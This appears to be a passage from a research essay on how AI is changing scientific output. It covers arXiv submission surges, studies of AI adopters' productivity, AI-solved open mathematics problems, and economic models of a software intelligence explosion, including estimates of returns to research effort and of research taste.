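Solo papers grew fastest. In the first nine months of 2026, they rose by 70 percent in mathematics and 71 percent in condensed matter, compared with 8 and 0 percent the year before. In quantitative biology, they rose by 44 percent even though the field's total fell. In experimental particle physics, where large collaborations report measurements, the share of solo papers did not rise. Contaldi suggests that established researchers may now finish alone what they once did with students, but arXiv's records don't include career stage, so this remains a guess.

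Prolific authors also became more common. The share of mathematics papers with at least one author who appeared on three or more papers that month rose from 7.8 percent in September 2025 to 23.5 percent in September 2026. Some of that rise would be expected simply because there were twice as many papers, so Contaldi also drew random samples from September 2026 that matched the number of papers in September 2025. In these samples the share was 10.8 percent. This modest increase from 7.8 percent is the better measure of whether output has become more unequal. But the sampling also removes about half of each prolific author's papers, so the 23.5 percent figure better describes what moderators have to deal with.

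### arXiv's submission limit

Those moderators are volunteers, and arXiv decided that they could no longer keep up. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter has been limited to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes this rule as a stopgap. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that "a relatively small proportion of authors" take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time with low-quality papers (quoted in Gault, 2026). That is compatible with broad growth in mathematics papers, since a few authors can take up a lot of time without writing most of the papers.

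The limit did not visibly reduce submissions in its first month. arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This fits the mathematics data, in which most authors post one or two papers a month. Co-authors can also take turns submitting, because the limit applies to the account that submits a paper, not to every author.

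Avasthi (2026) complains that the number of papers arXiv accepts now depends on how much moderators can read, not on how much science people do. If that limit tightens, arXiv's counts will become less useful as a measure of output. According to Gault, arXiv has also received more thin papers and more single studies split across several papers.

Contaldi's own paper shows how quickly a researcher can now produce a competent analysis with AI. An AI agent retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft in under four hours, while Contaldi sent it about 60 messages. Contaldi estimates that the work would have taken at least a working week by conventional methods. Saving that much time could explain a large rise in papers even if the number of important questions researchers answer stayed the same.

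### Do people who use AI write more?

Before 2026, the main evidence that AI raised output came from following individual researchers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). To detect text written with a language model, they had a model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and trained a detector on the differences in word choice. They counted researchers as adopters from the month of their first flagged abstract and compared them with similar researchers who had none.

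AI adopters' output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. The estimates ranged from 24 percent, for researchers on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89 percent, for researchers on bioRxiv with Asian names at institutions in Asia. We would expect this pattern if the models mainly helped with writing in English. The findings also raise a concern about quality, because papers written with AI were less likely to reach a journal or conference if their prose was more complex, while the opposite was true of papers written without it.

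In a 2026 comment, the economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet objected that the way the study dates adoption can produce a gain where none exists. The study counts an author as an adopter from their first flagged paper, so the month before adoption can't contain one. Months without a flagged paper tend to have few papers, so the study compares later output with an unusually low month. If the detector flags a random share p of all papers, that month contains on average only 1 − p of the author's normal output. Later months then look 1/(1 − p) times as productive, even if the author never used AI. The spurious gain is 17 percent at a flag rate of 14.7 percent, and 6 percent at a flag rate of 5.4 percent.

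Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that this happens but say the effect is too small to explain their result. When they compared their detector with a random one that flagged the same share of papers, adopters still gained an extra 13 percent with a lenient threshold and 20 percent with a strict one. They also classified adopters by their 2023 papers and compared the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, which avoids the poor month, and found that output was 17 to 25 percent higher. When they put future adopters in the comparison group, which should understate any real effect, they found a gain of about 7 percent.

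After these checks, the effect is still positive but probably smaller than originally estimated. The comparison of 2022 with 2024 has no comparison group, so its result includes the effects of anything else that changed between those years. The researchers found no effect when they repeated their tests on data from before ChatGPT. This supports their result, but those earlier years include the pandemic surge and its reversal, which could have hidden ordinary growth. The researchers also do not claim that AI caused the gain, which may partly reflect who adopts it, since people with several papers to finish have more reason than most to try a writing tool.

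Individual gains of this size may be consistent with arXiv's steady growth outside computer science before late 2025. If 15 percent of authors had each written 20 percent more, the total would have risen by only 3 percent. Monthly counts typically differ from the trend by about 5 percent, so a gradual rise of that size would be hard to see.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, and the health and life sciences, and found that most trends continued after 2022 much as before. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged in use, including "underscore" and "establish", but the variety of vocabulary and the density of scientific terms showed no comparable break. The topics of computer science papers had been growing more alike since 2015, and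 that trend slowed slightly.

The study is good evidence that chatbots did not quickly homogenise science, but weaker evidence about how fast papers appear. Most of its measures describe how researchers write, and its paper counts appear to grow faster in computer science and physics after 2022. Its data also cover only three years after ChatGPT's release and end before the 2026 surge, so the "not yet" in its title is an important qualification.

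### Open problems in mathematics

Counting solved problems avoids some of the faults of counting papers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then counts how many of the top 100 have been solved. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. Since at most 31 were resolved in those 34 years, the annual rate has risen by a factor of about 70 or more.

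The list is closer to a count of discoveries than any figure arXiv publishes. Nobody can add to the total by splitting one proof into five papers, and many able people have usually failed to solve a famous problem, which is some evidence that it is hard. Computers can also check many of the proofs. djbinder found no sign that AI systems pick problems that need only a single counterexample. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the previous decade.

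The measure is still imperfect. Each problem counts once, however much further research its solution leads to. Mentions measure fame, which depends partly on a problem's age and how easy it is to state. A problem solved in 1995 also had fewer years to be mentioned as an open problem than one solved in 2026, so the list may leave out some earlier successes.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems differently, by having language models compare pairs of problems and judge which matters more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts solutions to 90 of those 500 in a single OpenAI release in October 2026. The two lists share some biases, because language models learned what matters from the same literature, but the surge does not depend on one way of choosing problems.

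A fixed list of problems cannot support a claim of exponential growth for long. At 32 solved every six months, the remaining 68 problems on djbinder's list would last about 13 months, after which the rate would drop to zero regardless of how well mathematics was doing. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, has a similar worry about the field as a whole. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that people are mining the good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". He adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. A count of solved problems would rise during such a race without reflecting the harm from ideas being withheld.

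Mathematicians also do more than answer questions somebody has already asked. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, says his own best idea was mostly finding the right definitions, after which the rest followed. Other mathematicians have cited the preprint dozens of times, but it never appeared in a journal, and a list of famous problems would not include the idea. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any result in OpenAI's release, but expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas. On this view, part of the value of the solutions would come later, when people or other AI systems use them.

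### How many laboratories did it take?

The best-known results came from two companies. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published solutions or partial solutions to 372 of them on one day. It later withdrew three proofs. Leech and colleagues report that 63 percent of the 372 problems were fully solved and that special cases were settled in another 27 percent. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the announcement as four pages, with a formal proof of 17 million lines.

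This looks like the strong elite claim in an extreme form, since a handful of teams produced more famous results in months than the rest of the profession had in decades. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost to about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which is still far less than a mathematician's annual salary. These figures exclude the cost of developing the model.

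But the models learned from the work of many people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He had used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it. A count by author would credit both solutions to OpenAI. This is similar to the laboratory head who signs every paper, except that here the uncredited contributors may number in the thousands.

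Even within a single project, it can be hard to separate the human contribution from the AI's. Epoch AI's *open problems*, a benchmark of unsolved problems, quotes one author who thought it practically impossible to sharply separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Another credited the human collaborators with some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI decided not to count that problem as solved by AI.

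These results also don't show that either company was indispensable. Both had models capable of major proofs within about two months of each other, so losing one company might have delayed many results only briefly. But the two mostly solved different problems, and nobody has shown that each could have solved the other's.

### Why mathematics may be a special case

Nearly all work in mathematics can be done without a laboratory, whether by a person or an AI system. An AI system can try thousands of approaches cheaply and use a proof checker to test whether an argument is correct. But a chemist who wants to know whether a battery lasts ten years has to build one and run it until it wears out.

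The arXiv data mostly fit this difference. High-energy theory and high-energy experiment share conferences and funding, but growth in theory papers rose from 4 percent in 2025 to 22 percent in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14 to 11 percent. Within mathematics, the number of papers in differential geometry almost tripled between September 2025 and September 2026, while the number in the more computational subfields, such as optimisation, rose by 60 percent. Eagerness to use AI does not explain the pattern, since in the one survey Contaldi could find, economists and social scientists were the most likely to use a popular AI coding agent and mathematicians were the least likely.

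The particle physics comparison is weaker when papers are measured against their own trends, because experimental papers were 15 percent above trend and theory papers 14 percent, which is almost no difference. Contaldi gives more weight to the change in growth because the experimental trend was nearly flat and very noisy. arXiv also covers few of the laboratory sciences, and the quantitative biology figures are based on few papers, with only 249 in September 2026 after excluding those also listed under computer science.

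The time AI saves depends on how much of a project is desk work. Suppose a project in the imaginary battery field takes two weeks of planning, analysis and writing and fifty weeks of testing. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, the project takes 50.2 weeks instead of 52, a saving of less than 4 percent. With the same speedup, a proof that takes a year of desk work would be ready in just over five weeks. AI could still help the battery researchers a great deal by choosing better materials to test, so that fewer projects fail, but this would improve what they discover and hardly change how many papers they write.

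## What do forecasts of transformative AI assume about research effort and progress?

Most of the more careful forecasts of transformative AI assume that each advance takes more research effort than the last, but that AI could supply effort far faster than universities can train scientists. The more careful forecasts don't assume that scientific progress is exponential. Whether the added effort would accelerate progress depends on how easily AI systems can improve AI software, and on what research needs besides thinking.

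### Chollet's argument against an explosion

A simpler argument is that science grows exponentially, so AI that outperforms humans is only decades away and will then improve itself without limit. In *The Singularity is not coming*, AI researcher François Chollet calls the premise of exponential growth "extremely dubious". He sees roughly linear progress in every field he knows, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He dismisses patent counts as merely a measure of how many people do research.

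In a 2017 essay, Chollet applied this to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one. He argued that civilisation already improves itself in this way, and that such systems "tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement" (quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*). In an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he attributes this to bottlenecks, because speeding up one part of a system makes another part the limit.

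Chollet is right that papers and research effort have grown exponentially, and some counts of discoveries do look flat, such as the number of highly disruptive papers, which stayed about the same for six decades. But transistor counts grew exponentially, doubling about every two years for half a century. Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings rose in a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. It suggests that self-improving AI might also progress almost linearly. However, a player rated 100 points above another is expected to score 64 percent, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8. A program whose rating rises linearly therefore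 has exponentially growing odds against a fixed opponent.

Even proof that science had always grown exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, would not establish that an intelligence explosion will occur, because in an explosion the percentage rate itself rises. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, describes its central claim as growth in intelligence "at a rapidly accelerating rate".

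Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that, after three days of playing against itself, surpassed everything humans had learned about Go. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without knowledge that people took centuries to build up, but a game of Go takes few resources to play and has a clear winner, unlike most experiments. The computer scientist Boaz Barak's reply, *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), is more relevant to forecasting. He argued that simulating more people at higher speed would speed up discovery. Chollet's evidence shows how science progressed while human research effort grew by only about 4 percent a year, not what would happen if effort grew many times over in a single year.

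### When progress produces more research effort

Better chips didn't turn into chip designers, so companies had to hire more people to keep improving them. AI software could be different. If researchers halve the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many. Research effort S is then proportional to the level of software A, or S = k · A. Putting this into the ideas production function gives

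growth rate of A = α · (kA)^λ · A^(−β) = α · k^λ · A^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Forecasters usually write this condition as

r = λ/β > 1.

If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

Suppose AI systems have just taken over all AI research, the amount of hardware stays fixed, and 1,000 AI researchers achieve the first doubling in 30 days. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, which is 2.69 times as much if r is 0.7 and 1.64 times as much if r is 1.4. Each new doubling also has twice as many researchers working on it.

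| Doubling | AI researchers | Researcher-days needed, r = 0.7 | Time, r = 0.7 | Researcher-days needed, r = 1.4 | Time, r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | 30,000 | 30 days |
| Second | 2,000 | 80,800 | 40 days | 49,200 | 25 days |
| Third | 4,000 | 217,400 | 54 days | 80,800 | 20 days |

Research gets harder in both cases. With r at 1.4, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and all future doublings together would take only 167 days. Software can't become infinitely good in 167 days, so r would have to fall at some point. With r at 0.7, progress slows, but the first five doublings still take less than ten months and make the software 32 times as good. A forecaster who expects r to be below 1 can therefore still expect software to improve greatly within a year.

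The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.5 because AI researchers duplicate much of one another's work, and r is still 1.4, the second doubling takes 27 days instead of 25.

Most positive feedback loops die out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier. Xerox's engineers could use it while they designed the next model, but this hardly sped them up, because copying was a tiny part of their work.

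### Estimates of r for AI software

We can estimate r before AI systems do all the research, because it is the inverse of β/λ, which we can estimate from past growth. It is about 5 for chips and 0.2 to 0.3 for crop yields. Although r for chips is far above 1, progress in chips never became explosive, because people designed them.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, collects estimates for software. Most come from Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with research effort.

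| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson consider the image recognition estimate the most relevant to advanced AI, but its range includes values below 1. Epoch AI measured the decline in computing power needed to train these systems, but the feedback loop also depends on the computing power needed to run them.

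Eth and Davidson then adjust for improvements that the estimates leave out. Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools multiply the gains from better training, and new capabilities can matter more than efficiency. They think each of these might double r, which gives a range of 1 to 4. But researchers made the past gains while computing power was growing rapidly, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. These adjustments are educated guesses, and they are roughly large enough to change whether progress is forecast to accelerate or fizzle out.

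Counting researchers could instead bias the estimate of r downward, because average ability may fall as a field expands. Ekerdt and Wu found such a decline for American research as a whole.

The possible size of an explosion is even less certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human uses by adulthood, which would leave room for about 17 doublings before AI matched the brain's efficiency. Davidson and Houlden simulated the size and speed of an explosion using limits that Davidson estimated, partly by interviewing people about possible gains beyond the brain's efficiency. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson calls these limits especially speculative and agrees that a much wider range would be reasonable.

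### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a broader forecast about technology as a whole. They estimate that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. For example, the price of using language models with roughly GPT-3.5's ability fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in late 2022 to about $0.04 within three years. The computing power available to run AI also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends could multiply the number of AI systems doing research by 25 every year, even if each system got no smarter.

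They describe this as 600 times faster than the growth of human research effort, because 2,400 percent is 600 times 4 percent. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI research effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 17.7 years. Even that gap is very large, which is why a long record of human research may be a poor guide to what AI could do.

They next calculate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of normal technological progress into ten years. They use the ideas production function for the whole economy, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4:

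- When research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year.
- Raising that rate tenfold at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times as much effort.
- Keeping it there takes effort that grows ten times as fast as before, by 40 percent a year. Over a decade, that is another 29-fold increase.
- The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or about 620-fold.

In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would bring more than three hundred years of progress. The scenario has no software feedback loop, so the forecast doesn't depend on r being above 1.

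But the argument does need the equation to hold far outside the range of the data. American research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, and we can infer little from that about a ten-million-fold increase. With λ at 0.75, such a jump would initially make progress about 178,000 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, as it might if most of the remaining work had to happen in sequence. The same jump then makes progress only 13 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede in a footnote that in this version their case "no longer seems clear".

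### Is there enough computing power for experiments?

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If hardware is fixed, a million more AI researchers may just wait longer to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well research labour can replace computing power at leading AI companies. In their main model the two are strong substitutes, so more labour could sustain an intelligence explosion. When they account for the growing size of frontier experiments, they find almost no substitutability, which makes extra labour nearly useless without extra computing power. Neither result is conclusive because they had little data, especially on wages and on computing power used for research.

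Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. Whether this helps depends on how large the experiments must be. Suppose a company can run 100 large experiments a month, and its software then becomes twice as efficient. It can now run 200 experiments a month that reach the old level of ability. But if it learns only from models at the new frontier, and each of those takes as much computing power as the old experiments did, it can still run only 100 a month.

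They also argue that small experiments can replace large ones, citing OpenAI's prediction of some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This is good evidence that researchers can predict how a known method will perform at a larger scale, but weaker evidence that they can discover new methods at a small scale, because some ideas may work only in large models. Abundant AI labour could help by catching bugs before experiments start and stopping unpromising ones early.

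Training time is a related obstacle, because a leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson note that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If its software becomes 30 times as efficient, it could train the next model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

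In practice, hardware would not stay fixed. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. The two chip loops could relieve a shortage of computing power, but building factories takes much longer than changing software.

### Tasks that AI can't do

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who proposed a positive β) models research as a collection of tasks that all contribute to the result. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he asks how much faster progress would be if AI became infinitely good at some of them. In his main example, output is a harmonic average of the tasks, which gives the most weight to the slowest ones. The largest possible speed-up is then

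1 / (share of the original budget spent on tasks AI doesn't improve)².

About a third of research spending goes on equipment, buildings and materials, and two-thirds on people. If every task that machines do now became instant and free, research would speed up by a factor of 1 / (2/3)², or 2.25. Eliminating those tasks would multiply its speed by 1.5, and spending the money saved on the remaining tasks would multiply it by 1.5 again.

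| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely good | Budget share of the other tasks | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Half of current machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All current machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All current machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All current machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

Jones takes a tenfold speed-up as the standard for transformative AI. Reaching it requires AI to take over about half of the tasks that people do now, no matter how good it is at them. If AI takes over 80 percent of them, machines ten times as productive as today's are enough.

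Jones supports the harmonic average with an earlier study of hundreds of fields, in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found bottlenecks of about this strength in the typical field. That study compared team members with each other, not people with machines. As more intuitive evidence, he notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. He accepts that the speed-up could be enormous in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

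The main reply is that the share of tasks AI can do isn't fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this into the feedback loop. Better AI does more work per unit of computing power (efficiency) and can also perform a larger share of research tasks (capability). If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and an explosion needs both to be above 1. AI never has to automate the last task, as long as the share left to humans shrinks fast enough.

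| | Central estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Returns from efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Returns from capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Tadepalli bases the capability figure on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has been doubling every four to seven months. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but one occurs in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest gains. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could shift the forecast substantially in either direction.

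This answers Jones's objection only for AI research. The model assumes slightly weaker bottlenecks than his main example does, but with his bottlenecks and nothing else changed, the capability estimate would still be well above 1. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the 49 percent would probably be lower if Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate is right.

### Research that has to happen in the physical world

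The need for physical experiments limits the broader progress being forecast more than it limits progress in software. In the imaginary battery field, each project needs fifty weeks of testing, so a million AI researchers could design thousands of batteries overnight but would still have to wait fifty weeks for the results.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best experiments and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some tests, and people, and later robots, could run more tests in parallel. To allow for the physical limits that remain, they give thinking 70 percent of the weight in research and physical inputs 30 percent, and hold the physical inputs fixed. With these weights, the increase in effort needed for a century of progress in a decade rises from 620-fold to about 7,400-fold. They round this up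 to 10,000-fold, still far below the ten-million-fold increase in their conservative scenario.

This allowance is generous to AI because it uses a geometric average, in which enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. With Jones's harmonic average and 30 percent of the budget in tasks that AI can't improve, even infinitely good AI speeds up progress at most 11 times (1 / 0.3²). That is barely enough to fit a century of progress into a decade at the start, and the pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find, unless physical research also expanded. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether abundant thinking can replace experiments or only make better use of them.

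MacAskill and Moorhouse also disagree with Jones about the economy as a whole. They argue that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth even if medicine made none. Jones thinks that slow fields hold back the economy just as slow tasks hold back a research project, since people who can simulate anything still need houses, food and working hearts. His view seems more plausible for living standards, but the fast fields could still produce dangerous technologies quickly.

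### Which forecasts need exponential progress?

Only the simple extrapolation depends on science having progressed exponentially. It fails if Chollet is right that progress has been linear, but the feedback models can still work because they already include rising difficulty. Evidence that difficulty rises faster than AI research effort can, or that extra thinking soon stops helping, would weaken those models.

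The forecast of a century of progress in a decade uses past economic growth to estimate how quickly ideas get harder to find and to define a normal century. The forecast could still hold if progress were slower than that, because it depends on how progress responds to effort. The past growth of science as a whole matters even less for a software intelligence explosion, since AI software could have an r above 1 even if medicine and agriculture have an r of 0.3.

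These forecasts do rely on exponential trends in computing power and AI efficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on electricity and other inputs, probably by 2035. Their conservative scenario therefore assumes that training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human research effort. It still assumes that the computing power for running AI doubles every year for another ten years, and that AI software improves 2.5-fold a year.

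## Do a few researchers drive AI progress, and what if AI matched them?

The best AI researchers probably choose better experiments than typical researchers do, but estimates of how much better come mostly from small surveys. AI systems can now match experts at designing small experiments, but they do worse on tests of judging and proposing research ideas.

A company can run thousands of copies of an AI system, so how much it would gain from AI that matches the best researchers depends largely on how much better they are than typical ones. Skill matters even more when computing power is scarce, because extra copies can't run more experiments, but more skilled copies can choose better ones.

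### Automated coding, then research taste

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it presents a model in which a laboratory's research effort is the product of two things. One is how many experiments it can run, which depends on coding labour and computing power. The other is research taste, or skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The model has three stages:

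- AI systems take over coding, until they could replace a company's entire coding staff. Experiments get faster, but computing power increasingly limits them.
- AI systems improve in research taste until they equal the top human researcher. The group calls such a system a superhuman AI researcher, because it would make all human researchers obsolete.
- AI systems then improve themselves. A superintelligent AI researcher is as far ahead of the top human as two of the gaps between the top human and the median researcher.

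The size of that gap is an assumption. According to a comment by a reader who had discussed the model with two of its builders, the median researcher in the model has a taste of 1, and the best in a thousand, who is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7. The logarithm of taste follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount, 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53.

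The spread assumed here for taste is narrow compared with the spread in output. If taste varied as much as the number of papers per scientist, the best researcher in a thousand would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste. But taste is only one of the things a productive researcher needs. In Shockley's model, which has eight equally important abilities, a person one standard deviation above the median in one ability is 1.57 times as good at it as the median person, which is almost the same as the assumption for taste.

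A superintelligent AI researcher would be a little over nine standard deviations above the median, so its taste would be about 3.7^(9/3), or 50 times the median's. The reader had no idea whether such a researcher could find ideas 50 times as good. One of the builders replied with a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that a standard deviation adds about as much near the top of the profession as it does on average between the median and the top.

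The survey supports equal steps among humans, but it can't test them at nine standard deviations, where a bell curve would put fewer than one person in a billion billion. The steps could get larger, because a researcher better than everyone before could easily find ideas that nobody else had been able to reach. They could also get smaller as experiments become nearly as informative as they can be. The model includes a ceiling on taste, so growth eventually slows.

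### What if the gap were larger?

The model can produce what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone keep accelerating progress, without more computing power or better coding. This requires taste to improve faster than further progress gets harder, much like the condition that r is above 1. If taste rises in proportion to A^m, where A is the efficiency of AI software, m has to be greater than β. The group's median values appear to be 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by 19 percent but makes further progress 24 percent harder. Each doubling of taste then takes about 20 percent longer than the last, so there is no singularity. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

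The value of m depends on how quickly AI moves up the human range and how much each step is worth. The gap between the top and median researchers determines how much each step is worth, so we can work out what other gaps would imply if everything else stayed the same.

| Top researcher's taste, relative to the median | Gain in taste when software efficiency doubles | Length of each doubling of taste, relative to the last |
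|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 3.7 | 19% | 1.2 |
| 6.25 | 27% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.82 |

The predicted outcome switches between slowing and accelerating progress at a gap of about 5.3, so a fairly small error in estimating how good the best researchers are could reverse the prediction.

### Averages and leaders

The model uses the average taste of a laboratory's researchers, so a small elite has almost no effect. If 3 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers have a taste of 3.7 and the other 997 have a taste of 1, the average is (997 + 3 × 3.7) / 1,000, or 1.008. If the three left, research effort would fall by less than 1 percent.

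Real laboratories work differently if the three decide what everyone else does. The reader who summarised the model suspected that top researchers add much more than their share of the average because they set directions. The builder replied that the group had planned to replace the average but ran out of time.

The group's survey of laboratory researchers for AI 2027 gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It produced two estimates:

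- A laboratory staffed entirely by top researchers would make progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers.
- The same all-top laboratory would make progress 2.5 times as fast as a real laboratory.

The ratio of these two figures implies that a real laboratory is already 2.5 times as fast as one staffed only by median researchers. Averaging can't explain this gap, because with the spread the model assumes, the average researcher has only 1.09 times the median researcher's taste. If the survey is roughly right, top researchers already guide much of what real laboratories do. That supports the claim that a few researchers drive progress, but it also means that a company has less to gain from AI that matches them.

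Both estimates are guesses about laboratories that have never existed. The 6.25 is an estimate of how much the quality of researchers matters, which a forecaster needs to predict the effect of further improvements in AI. The 2.5 is an estimate of what a company would gain by raising all its researchers to the level of its best. Using 6.25 for this gain would count the contribution of the existing leaders twice.

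### Why pay is weak evidence

AI companies pay as if a few researchers mattered enormously. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a star at a leading company. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the star is hundreds of times as good.

The essay explains why that doesn't follow, using what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work can reach a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace one better person. Usain Bolt won the 2012 Olympic 100 metres by 0.12 seconds, but most people can't name the runner-up.

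Both conditions hold in AI. Suppose a company has $20 billion in annual revenue, and one candidate's choices would raise it by 0.5 percent more than the next candidate's. The better candidate is worth up to $100 million a year more, however small the difference in ability. Competition to be first raises pay further. Star researchers may also know the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run, and many of them manage teams, so part of their pay isn't for research skill.

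Epoch AI gives an example of why having more researchers can't replace having better ones. In it, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because the laboratory can still run only ten experiments and gets useful insights from two.

In the same example, copying the star would add nothing if the star already chooses all ten experiments, because a thousand AI copies would also get three insights from them. The copies would add much more in a laboratory where weaker researchers make most of the choices, or where many small decisions never reach the star. We can't tell which kind of laboratory a company has from what it pays researchers.

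### Many small improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives some idea of how many innovations it takes to improve AI software. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post counted 58 records and a speed-up of about 25 times in less than two years. If every record had contributed equally, each would have made training only about 5.7 percent faster (25^(1/58) ≈ 1.057).

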